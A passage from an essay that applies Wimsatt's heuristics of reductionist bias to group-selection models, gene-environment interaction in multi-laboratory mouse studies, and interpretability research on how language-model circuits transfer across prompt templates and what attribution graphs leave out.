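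In a passage from 1987 that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Maynard Smith says there is no reason to expect groups to evolve traits that ensure their own survival unless they are "sufficiently isolated for like to beget like". The migrant pool violates a condition close to this one. So by 1987, at least, Maynard Smith had considered group heredity and doubted that real groups have enough of it. If so, part of what Wimsatt diagnoses as a blind spot was an empirical judgement, which biologists would have to test by studying how real groups form.

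Interpretability researchers make a similar simplification when they replace the activations of everything outside a circuit with averages, much as the modellers replaced each founder's group of origin with the average group. The parallel is limited, because an interpretability researcher can run the intact network on the same sentences and measure how much the averaging changes the result, which someone with only a migrant-pool model cannot do. Wade's beetle experiments came closer to such a check.

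### Selecting whole populations in the laboratory

Wade kept flour beetles, *Tribolium castaneum*, in separate laboratory populations and selected whole populations by the number of beetles they contained. He used propagule pools, so a population's descendants stayed together and differences between populations could persist from one generation to the next. Population size responded to the selection. Goodnight lists this work, published in 1977, as the first experimental study of group selection. Wade and others later varied the size of the founding groups, the extinction of populations and the migration between them.

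In a later experiment, Goodnight selected for leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Each treatment had nine populations of 16 plants. To select groups for large leaves, he kept the three populations with the highest average leaf area. To select for small leaves he kept the three with the lowest average, and as a control he kept three at random. Each surviving population then founded three new ones. Within populations, he also selected the eight plants with the largest leaves, the eight with the smallest, or a random eight as parents. Combining the three kinds of group selection with the three kinds of individual selection gave nine treatments, so he could measure the effect of group selection both when it worked with individual selection and when it worked against it.

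Goodnight's table covers laboratory studies of beetles, plants, rats, hens and communities of microbes, all of which found a significant response to group selection. He says the responses were always larger, and often far larger, than the classical models would lead one to expect, although he concedes that the exact expected response is hard to determine. The results count against the claim that group selection is too weak to matter under any realistic conditions. They do not show how often it occurs in nature, because the experimenter decides which populations survive and how new ones form. Using a propagule pool in the laboratory is a choice about the environment, just as using a migrant pool in a model is.

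One of Goodnight's experiments suggests why the responses were so large. He kept two species of flour beetle, *T. castaneum* and *T. confusum*, together in small communities, and selected whole communities for higher or lower population size or emigration rate in one of the species. This gave four traits and eight treatments, with two replicates of each. All four traits responded. When he separated the species, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared. When he put each selected species with unselected beetles of the other species, the differences in emigration returned, but those in population size did not. The response in population size had required both selected partners. Someone who saw only the intact communities might well have credited one species with genes for a large population, when the effect also depended on the genes of the other species. Selection among communities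 can act directly on such a combination of genes, which selection within either species cannot do.

### The reply from kin selection

Many biologists accept these experiments and still see no need for a separate theory of group selection. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that an altruistic trait can spread if it helps relatives, who are likely to carry the same alleles. His rule says that it spreads when

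r × b > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their relatedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that West, Griffin and Gardner consider this approach, called kin selection, easier to apply than group selection. They also hold that it covers every case, since no theoretical or empirical example of group selection resists an explanation by kin selection. On this view, the flour beetles are an interesting case of something that biologists already understood.

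Kin selection and group selection are closely related mathematically, and Wade (1985) set out the relationship in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*. Goodnight argues that what Hamilton called relatedness is, more generally, the proportion of genetic variance that lies among groups.

Suppose that the 20 founding gene copies in the earlier example are 20 individuals with one copy each, and that each bearer of the allele gives up c offspring and adds b offspring to its group, shared equally among all 20 members, including itself. The total variance is p(1 − p) = 0.25. With a migrant pool, the share among groups is 0.0125/0.25 = 0.05, so the allele spreads only if b is more than 20 times c. In that case the bearer's own twentieth of the benefit exceeds its cost, so the trait is not a sacrifice. If each group has a single parent, the share is 0.06/0.25 = 0.24,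 and the allele spreads when b is more than about 4.2 times c. A benefit of 10c would then be enough, even though the bearer would recover only half its cost.

This calculation shows that if the kin-selection theorists are right, Wimsatt could no longer argue that biologists had missed a separate cause of evolution by focusing on genes and organisms. But his complaint about the migrant pool would still hold, because a modeller who uses Hamilton's rule needs a value for r, which depends partly on how groups form. Anyone who assumes a migrant pool gets a low r and concludes that sacrifice cannot spread, whether the model is framed as group selection or kin selection. Kin-selection theorists can also avoid this mistake by measuring relatedness in real populations instead of assuming it.

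Gene interactions are a more serious problem for the claim to cover every case. In a passage in a later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gardner and Welch, who defend the gene's-eye approach, concede that leaving out interactions between genes can produce an incomplete and "potentially quite inaccurate" account of how evolution proceeds. They think the approach still works as a theory of adaptation, because such a theory aims to explain why organisms have the traits they do. Limiting the approach to adaptation is reasonable, but it is the kind of narrowing that Wimsatt wants researchers to declare.

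Some biologists reject the equivalence. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson claim that Hamilton's rule almost never holds, whereas Gardner, West and Wild say that it holds very widely. The philosophers Birch and Okasha think the two camps are using different versions of the rule. The first camp's version requires strong assumptions about costs and benefits, while the second's defines b and c as statistical averages, which fit almost any case. Birch and Okasha accept that kin selection and group selection are equivalent as ways of dividing up evolutionary change statistically, but add that one may still describe the causes more accurately in a particular case. If so, the equations alone cannot show whether Goodnight's beetle communities responded because of relatedness or because of how the species interacted.

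### Mistaking who benefits

Wimsatt also takes an example for item 17, mistaking a means for an end or misidentifying the system that benefits, from the dispute over gene and group selection. Richard Dawkins's 1976 book *The Selfish Gene* presents organisms as machines for preserving genes, and Wimsatt accuses him of denying that selection acts on any unit above the gene.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the question "What does selection act on?" into four: which things selection acts on directly, which pass on copies of themselves, which acquire adaptations, and which benefit in the long run. In the *Arabidopsis* experiment, selection for small leaves acted on whole populations, because Goodnight kept or discarded them whole. The alleles for small leaves were copied from one generation to the next. The populations gained no adaptation that would help them outside the laboratory.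 Genes may be the ultimate beneficiaries, but that is no reason to doubt that selection acted on groups.

Dawkins later treated organisms as the immediate targets of selection and genes as what selection preserves, so Wimsatt's charge fits the 1976 book better than the later work. Wynne-Edwards made the opposite, holistic mistake when he took the good of the group to be the purpose of restrained breeding. Williams replied that a trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason. A herd may do well because its members run fast, for example, even though that speed evolved because it helped individuals survive. Wynne-Edwards's mistake is the reason many of his critics became so wary of groups.

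Wright, who had his own theory of selection among groups, thought the critics then made a mistake of their own. Winther and colleagues explain that he distinguished selection for the advantage of the group from selection among groups that spreads traits useful to individual organisms. In his theory, a local population that happens upon a good combination of genes sends out more migrants, and the combination spreads to other populations without any organism sacrificing itself for the group. In 1980 he complained that the advocates of selfish genes had refuted selection for group advantage and concluded that selection was almost entirely a matter of genes, without discussing the other kind of selection among groups. In 1985 Williams accepted that selection among populations must play some role in the evolution of a species, but still thought it unimportant for the origin and maintenance of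 adaptations.

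## Holding the environment, or the prompts, constant

The group-selection modellers simplified the environment in their equations. Experimenters simplify it in the laboratory by giving every organism the same food, temperature and housing. They have good reason to, because if two groups of mice live under identical conditions and differ only in their genes, the genes must account for any consistent difference in behaviour. But this practice, which Wimsatt calls environmental control (item 9 on his list), can lead researchers to attribute to the organism alone what depends on both the organism and its environment. He calls this mistake descriptive localization (item 1). Failing to record an environment that varies, which he calls focused observation (item 8), can lead to the same mistake.

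### Two genotypes in two environments

A reaction norm is a curve showing the phenotype that one genotype produces in each of several environments. Suppose mice of genotype A score 10 on a test in environment 1 and 20 in environment 2, while mice of genotype B score 20 in environment 1 and 10 in environment 2, so that the two reaction norms cross.

A laboratory keeps equal numbers of A and B mice in environment 1. Every A mouse scores 10 and every B mouse scores 20, so the average is 15, the variance is 5² = 25, and genotype accounts for all of it. The laboratory reports that the differences are entirely genetic and that B is the high-scoring genotype. A second laboratory, which keeps its mice in environment 2, also reports that the differences are entirely genetic, but finds that A is the high-scoring genotype. As with the allele in the greenhouse, each finding is correct only for the environment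 in which it was made.

A third laboratory puts half of each genotype in each environment. The variance is still 25, but A and B now both average 15, and so do the two environments. The whole variance comes from the interaction between genotype and environment, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. If this laboratory failed to note which mouse lived where, it would see both A and B mice scoring 10 or 20 with no pattern, and would probably conclude that genes make no difference and that the variation is chance. So neglecting the environment can bias results against the system as well as in its favour. In this example, a laboratory would overestimate the genotype's role by holding the environment constant and underestimate it by failing to record the environment.

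Intermediate cases fall in between. If a fraction w of each genotype lives in environment 1, A averages 20 − 10w and B averages 10 + 10w, and genotype accounts for a share of the variance equal to

(2w − 1)²

This is 100% when all the mice live in environment 1, 64% when nine-tenths of them do, 25% when three-quarters do, and zero when half do. The genes and their reaction norms are the same in every case.

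The biologist Richard Lewontin made this point in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). Analysis of variance divides the variation in a trait into portions for genotype, environment and their interaction. Lewontin argued that geneticists were wrong to read these portions as a measure of how much each cause matters, because the portions depend on the mix of genotypes and environments in the population studied. He also doubted that it always makes sense to ask how much each cause matters. If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions to the wall by counting bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more. He wanted biologists to study reaction norms instead. For human traits, his main concern, that is rarely possible, because nobody can raise people with the same genes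 in a series of chosen environments.

How much harm this does depends on the shape of the reaction norms. If B scored 10 points more than A in every environment, a geneticist could measure the difference in one environment and safely expect it in the others, though genotype would still account for a smaller share of the variance as the environments became more varied. But a geneticist who has worked in only one environment cannot know whether the norms are parallel or cross.

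### The same mice in three laboratories

Experimenters might hope to avoid the problem by agreeing on one standard environment. *Genetics of Mouse Behavior* (Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek, 1999) tested how well that works in laboratories in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. All three tested the same inbred strains, whose members are almost genetically identical, and a knockout that lacked one serotonin receptor. The laboratories ran the same six tests at the same time, with the same apparatus and protocols, and matched many details of the animals' care. The tests covered general activity, anxiety in a raised maze, balance on a rotating rod, swimming to a visible platform, response to cocaine, and preference for alcohol over water.

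The strains differed markedly on all six tests. Despite the matching, the laboratories also obtained systematically different results, and on some tests the size of a genetic difference depended on the laboratory. *Different Data from Different Labs*, a fuller analysis by Wahlsten and colleagues in 2003, reported that the three laboratories had essentially agreed on alcohol preference and on learning to swim to the platform. On general activity, the response to cocaine and the raised maze, the differences between strains depended strongly on the laboratory. It hardly mattered whether the mice had come from a supplier or grown up on site.

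The laboratories still differed in some ways. For example, the Edmonton experimenter was allergic to mice and wore a respirator. Nobody knew which of the remaining differences mattered, so nobody could have known which ones to record. The 1999 paper warned that a laboratory describing a new mutant may obtain results peculiar to that laboratory. A geneticist who reported that a mutation "makes mice anxious" after using one maze in one building would be making the error of item 1, and repeating the experiment in the same building would not reveal it.

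Alcohol preference was consistent across all three laboratories, so a geneticist could treat it as a property of the strains, at least in laboratories of this kind. Experimenters cannot tell in advance which traits will replicate in other laboratories, but they can find out by testing them there.

### From one template to "the circuit"

In interpretability, the kind of prompt is part of the environment. A researcher finds a circuit on prompts from one or a few templates and calls it the model's circuit for the task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that researchers speak of "the IOI circuit" for indirect object identification as if the task had only one. They also cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which found that this circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs.

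Rai and colleagues carried out something close to a reaction-norm study of circuits. Their four tasks were indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what box D contains. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, keeping each task the same but changing the number of items, the wording or order, or the kind of thing named. They ran the variants on GPT-2 small and two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably.

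For each variant, they used 600 prompts to estimate how much every connection in the model affected the answer, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from the same variant and then on prompts from other variants that differed in one respect.

GPT-2 small provides an example on two variants of the indirect-object task, one with ordinary names and one with "Person X" and "Person Y". On prompts with names, the circuit found on names scored 0.73 and the circuit found on letters scored 0.60. On prompts with letters, the circuit found on letters scored 0.83 and the circuit found on names scored 0.56. The two lines cross, like the reaction norms of A and B. Unlike the genotypes, however, each circuit was chosen for its performance in one environment, so it is no surprise that it does better there.

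To decide when a circuit had failed to transfer, Rai and colleagues calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of the variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the imported circuit

with both measured on the same prompts. In the example, the circuit found on names has a shortfall on letters of 0.83 − 0.56 = 0.27. Some shortfall could arise by chance, because a different sample of 200 test prompts would give a slightly different score. They therefore resampled the test prompts thousands of times and counted a failure only when the shortfall exceeded 95% of the differences that resampling alone produced. For a typical variant this threshold was about 0.06.

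They compared 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately:

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in only 32% of pairs. This figure depends heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, many of them comparisons among the same eight variants. In the other three tasks combined, circuits transferred in both directions in 15 of 35 pairs. Transfer never failed in sequence completion, so changing the form of the prompt does not always matter.

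The largest drop that Rai and colleagues discuss comes from entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B. Their prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes and varied only in which box the question was about. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93, while the circuit found on first-box prompts scored 0.27, which is 0.66 lower. They describe this as the first-box circuit falling from 0.93, but their full results give that circuit 0.80 on its own prompts. The comparison between the two circuits on the same prompts still holds. The eighth-box circuit did not fail on questions about the first box, where it scored 1.22.

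A one-way result like this is hard to interpret. The eighth-box circuit may contain everything the model uses for the first box and more, or the model may use two different mechanisms that share some parts. Rai and colleagues therefore base their claim of different mechanisms on the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Three of these pairs come from changing names to letters, one in each model. Another, in Llama, compares sentences containing three people with sentences that insert an extra clause about one of them. The remaining three compare the eighth position in a list of boxes with an earlier one.

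Two features of the test could distort these counts in opposite directions. First, the test penalizes only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots the full model counts as a success. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, compared with 1.11 for the circuit found on lists of two. This counts as a successful transfer, although the imported circuit behaves less like the full model. Treating overshoots as failures would reduce the number of successful transfers. Second, the resampling accounts for chance in the test prompts but not in the 600 prompts used to find the circuit. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58 (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either), so some apparent failures between variants may come from this instability.

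### Averaging two tasks into one circuit

Rai and colleagues also tested what happens when researchers vary the prompts but then average over them. Circuit-finding methods normally score each connection on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and build one circuit from the averages. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two different tasks in equal numbers and looked for a single circuit.

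In Llama, the circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks, however, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The method had joined parts of two circuits and returned them as one. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two circuits.

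Rai and colleagues found the same thing, to varying degrees, in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried with their main method, and in seven of nine with a cruder method. In one exception, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively captured one task and not the other. The researchers conclude only that faithfulness can fail to reveal merging.

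When the environment is unrecorded, averaging makes the crossed genotypes look equal, because A's low score in one environment cancels its high score in the other. Averaging over prompts while ignoring a difference between them can instead make two circuits look like one. A connection that matters greatly for addition and not at all for entity binding still keeps half its score, which may be enough to place it in the top 5%.

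Researchers keep their prompts, so they can sort them afterwards. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter on each, and then finding a circuit for each group. When they grouped a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts given to GPT-2 small, each of the seven groups contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, though here the researchers set the number of groups, and the resulting circuits each clearly covered a different variant in only four of those pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method therefore detects large differences between prompts but is unreliable for subtle ones.

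### Templates that activate different circuits

Earlier researchers had noticed that rewording the prompts could change a circuit greatly, even when people judged the task to be the same. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts from several templates of one task, found a separate circuit for each prompt, and measured the overlap between every pair. They did this for subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject), indirect object identification, and a task about comparing numbers, using GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M.

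The circuits clustered by template. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) used another method and found similar families of prompts for the indirect-object task. A single Name Mover Head, which copies the name into the answer, could carry different signals under different templates while still performing its general role.

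Researchers often look for a circuit so that they can change the model's behaviour by adjusting it. Wu and colleagues are pessimistic about this approach. If each template can activate different connections, and the number of templates is unlimited, an adjustment that works on known templates may fail on a new one. In one of their cases, a circuit found to encourage plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs when they applied it to another.

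They also asked whether a different way of training might give a model one circuit per task. Some researchers train language models in which most weights are zero, partly because these models have smaller circuits that are easier to interpret. As the number of non-zero weights fell, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount. The model may have been reusing the few parts it had left rather than merging its ways of doing one task.

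However, low overlap between circuits is weaker evidence than a failed transfer, because two circuits may contain different connections and still do the same job. Most of the evidence from Wu and colleagues concerns overlap, so it establishes more firmly that different prompts yield different circuits than that the model computes the answer differently.

### Circuits that carry over

Some circuits do generalize to prompts other than those used to find them. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the number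 of the subject, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb.

They evaluated the circuit with two measures. Necessity is the proportion of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. Sufficiency is the shift in the model's preference towards the other verb when they copy in the circuit's activations from the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number, as a proportion of the shift caused by changing the subject itself. On the original template, the circuit was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient.

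They then tested the same circuit on other kinds of sentence. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, necessity was 76% or 86%, depending on the type of clause, and sufficiency was 80% or 89%. When nothing separated them, necessity was 67% and sufficiency was 78%. On 80 natural sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the figures were 73% and 82%. The researchers constructed the opposite-number version of each natural sentence by hand, but they had not designed the originals around the circuit.

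This is good evidence that a circuit is not always specific to the template on which researchers found it. However, the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb, and activations copied from the simplest sentences had a weak effect on other sentences. Yao and colleagues also chose the neurons partly by hand and do not claim to have found everything in the model that contributes to agreement. Their result is compatible with the near-zero overlaps in GPT-2 small, since the two studies used different models and measured different things. A model may use the same small core for many sentences, along with other connections that vary by template.

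One reason to expect a stable core is that, according to Makou and colleagues, Sun (2025) found that the stability of a model's circuit across inputs predicts how well the model generalises. If this holds widely, a model whose circuit changes from one form of a problem to another would be more likely to fail on a new form.

Makou and colleagues argue that many differences between circuits do not reflect differences in how the model works. They gave five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The model sees five random words and a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a control that mixed them, each with three independent sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

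Circuits for common and rare words differed, but so did circuits found on different samples of the same frequency band, so the difference between common and rare words may not reflect specialisation. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Even so, a circuit's accuracy hardly changed when it was tested on another sample from the same band.

They next looked at connections that appeared in the circuit for only one band. If these served that band in particular, adding them to the connections that all the circuits shared should help mostly on that band. In the largest model, adding them raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the other models, between 81% and 96% carried over. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. The model has several routes that would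 work, and the method for finding circuits keeps one or another depending on small differences between prompts.

To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small networks on a task in which a marker at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six networks, they first confirmed by ablation that the two rules depended on different components. Their usual tests then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

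When Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, varying the frequency of the nouns, they again found different but interchangeable circuits. But in the copying task, transfer was uneven. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while those found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. Circuit size cannot explain the one-way transfers in entity binding, because Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of the model's connections.

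The claim that many circuits are one mechanism counts mainly against studies that rely on overlap between circuits. Makou and colleagues recommend testing every circuit under every condition before concluding that the mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues did this, at least among variants that differed in a single respect, and found seven pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's variant. In their main comparison, Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompt but not their arrangement, whereas the largest drop in Qwen2.5-7B came from asking about a different position in a list. The result from Makou and colleagues is a reason to doubt that every difference between templates reflects a different computation, but it does not explain the cases in which a circuit stops working.

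### Prompts on file, and prompts nobody has written

Researchers in Edmonton could not exactly reproduce the air, noise and handling in Portland, but an interpretability researcher can give a stored prompt to the same model again a year later. The bias of focused observation therefore recurs only in a mild form. Interpretability researchers may discard information about prompt templates when they average over a dataset, but they can usually recover it, while a geneticist who forgot to note where each mouse lived might never be able to.

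Environmental control is the most serious of the three biases for language models, but it is also among the easiest to correct, because running extra prompts takes little compute. Rai and colleagues published 817 faithfulness scores, each for one circuit on one kind of prompt.

But prompts are harder to cover than an animal's environments. If a geneticist knows how flies develop at 18, 22 and 26 degrees, it is usually reasonable to guess what happens at 24. Templates rarely lie on such a scale, though positions in a list do. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60–0.76, while those for the first and eighth overlapped by only 0.41, and transfer also weakened with distance. There is no similar way to measure how far "John gave a drink to" is from a passive sentence or a line of dialogue, so we can't safely interpolate between such templates.

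Studying only a finished model also holds the stage of training constant. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through its training and found that it had learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of the steps, when two attention heads carried most of the information about grammatical number. Later a different head took over, while accuracy stayed above 90%. None of ten training runs of a smaller model had the same three leading heads early and late. Someone who examined only the final model could describe its circuit correctly, but would be wrong to assume that the model needs that head to make verbs agree.

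To get around the unlimited supply of templates, Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, but researchers could still be wrong about whether a new prompt belongs to the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method yet exists for deciding which templates belong together.

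## Drawing the boundary of the system too tightly

Researchers who hold the prompts constant have already placed them outside the system. Three more heuristics on Wimsatt's list can make a badly placed boundary hard to notice. Interface determinism (item 3) includes, besides the black-box behaviourism described earlier, the assumption that the environment matters only through its inputs to the system and its responses to the system's outputs. Modelling localization (item 5) is the habit of explaining a property of the system by a mechanism inside it, when the real mechanism may connect the system to others. Generalization (item 7) is the habit of improving a simple model by adding internal detail.

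Suppose a mouse loses weight because a stronger cage-mate keeps it away from the food. A physiologist who treats the mouse alone as the system records how much it eats, looks for a fault in its appetite and measures one hormone after another. Each step is sensible, but none leads to the cage-mate because they all examine only the mouse that is losing weight.

Wimsatt adds, as a corollary to item 5, that researchers who look only inside a system tend to rank structure above function, because nobody can say what a part is for without mentioning the larger system it serves. He also observes that reductionists often have to widen the boundary to solve a problem, "becoming, in a way, more holistic as they succeed". Most of those who succeed without widening it, he says, have replaced the original problem with a part of it that they can solve locally.

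### Heredity without development

Wimsatt's example of such a swap is the split between how parents transmit traits and how traits develop. Morgan's group in effect drew the boundary around the chromosomes and left the growing organism outside it. They used a fly's body mainly to infer which alleles the fly carried.

The narrow question had great advantages. To place a gene on a chromosome, the group had to tell white-eyed flies from red-eyed ones and count them, but did not have to know how a fly makes pigment. Wimsatt credits François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who studied bacteria after the discovery of DNA's structure, with the first insight into how cells control their genes, and says an explanation of development was still far off even then. A geneticist who had insisted on locating genes and explaining development together would have waited decades to draw the first chromosome map.

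Muller's argument that transmission and development have distinct causes justified separating them, but only as an approximation. Wimsatt notes that temperature during the formation of eggs and sperm affects how often chromosomes exchange segments, and that differences in survival alter the ratios a geneticist counts. Suppose two genes separate in 20% of eggs, so that of 1,000 eggs, 400 carry both mutations, 400 carry neither and 200 carry just one. If every egg becomes an adult fly, the geneticist finds 200 separations in 1,000. But if half the flies with both mutations die from poor development before the geneticist counts them, the geneticist finds 200 in 800, or 25%, and places the genes too far apart. Counting the dead would correct this effect of development on the measurement of transmission, but only a geneticist who thought about development would know to do it.

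The group was often right to repair its model by changing its internal details. For example, the distances between genes failed to add up because of double exchanges within the chromosome, so an appeal to development would not have helped. Items 5 and 7 count as heuristics partly because they often work.

The narrow boundary led to a mistake that came to light much later. Morgan warned in 1915 that a gene's place on the map had nothing to do with where in the body its effects appear, which fitted the results of breeding experiments. Biologists later discovered the Hox genes, which lie along the chromosome in the same order as the body regions they help to shape. Wimsatt notes the irony that the claim that proved wrong must have seemed among Morgan's safest. Some biologists now want to move the boundary further out. Scott Gilbert argued in 2001 that conditions outside the organism activate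 so many genes during development that biologists should study development and ecology together.

### How an attribution graph is built

Interpretability researchers have deliberately drawn and documented one comparable boundary. An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building these graphs, and a companion paper applies it to nine behaviours of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

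The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites a set of activations as a sum of features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% (0% would be perfect).

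They then choose a prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and put the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. Errors accumulate from layer to layer. In tests on an 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only half of the prompts. To study a single prompt more exactly, the researchers make three changes:

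1. At each layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP block's true output and the transcoder's prediction.
2. They fix every attention weight at the value it had when the original model processed the prompt.
3. They also fix the denominators used in normalisation, a step in which the model divides a running sum by a measure of its size before a component reads it.

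The result, the local replacement model, reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The effect of one feature on another is now a simple product:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target

The weight of a connection covers every path from source to target that runs through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another MLP block. If a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a "basketball" feature with a weight of 1.5, the edge between them has a value of 3. If features for the word "sport" contribute another 1 and an error term contributes −0.5, the "basketball" feature receives 3.5 in total and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Error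 nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph does not show what causes them.

A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group and label the remaining features by hand. The graph for the Jordan prompt has two main routes, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour sports in general, and another from "Jordan" to features for basketball. When the researchers suppressed the features at the start of either route, the output changed greatly and the other route changed much less, as expected of parallel paths.

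### What the frozen parts leave out

A graph of this kind shows what information the attention heads carry between tokens, but not why they attend to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word rather than another. Earlier studies of simpler models had already provided a good explanation, in which certain heads attend to the word that followed the last occurrence of the current one. Ameisen and colleagues concede that, compared with this explanation, one might see the graph as a step backwards.

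The omission is easy to see in a simplified formula. What a head carries from an earlier token to the current one is roughly

contribution = attention weight × content

Suppose the weight on "Sally" is 0.9 and its content contributes 3 units to the output per unit of weight, for a total of 2.7. If a word other than "Aunt" had come before the name, the weight might have been 0.1 and the total 0.3. Most of the 2.7 units then depend on both "Aunt" and "Sally", but the graph attributes all of them to "Sally" because the calculation treats 0.9 as a constant. The geneticist in the greenhouse made the same mistake by attributing to the allele centimetres that also required nitrogen.

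A multiple-choice question causes a similar problem. The model correctly answers "B" when asked when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases the missing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

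Researchers usually test a graph by suppressing or amplifying features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted. They keep the attention weights fixed during these experiments too, so neither the graph nor the test captures influences that work by redirecting attention.

The scores that researchers use to compare graphs have the same limitation. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through features, not error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors. On one prompt, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Fixing an attention weight creates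 no error node, so a graph could score perfectly on both and still leave the choice of "Sally" unexplained.

Better transcoders raise these scores without changing what the scores omit. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a new transcoder design that beats Per-Layer TopK by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness with the same budget of active features per token. This resembles item 7, since it adds detail to what the graph already covers. The rest of Wimsatt's diagnosis does not fit Ameisen and colleagues, however. They did not blame every failure on poor features, published the prompts on which their graphs failed, and named attention as one of the most important subjects for future work.

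Three other gaps don't involve attention. When a request for malware was disguised by mixing capital and small letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also show only active features by default. The model sometimes answers a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, and the graph leaves those features out. Finally, fixing the normalisation may distort the size of effects. When the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They suspect that the missing normalisation explains why the sizes diverged so much.

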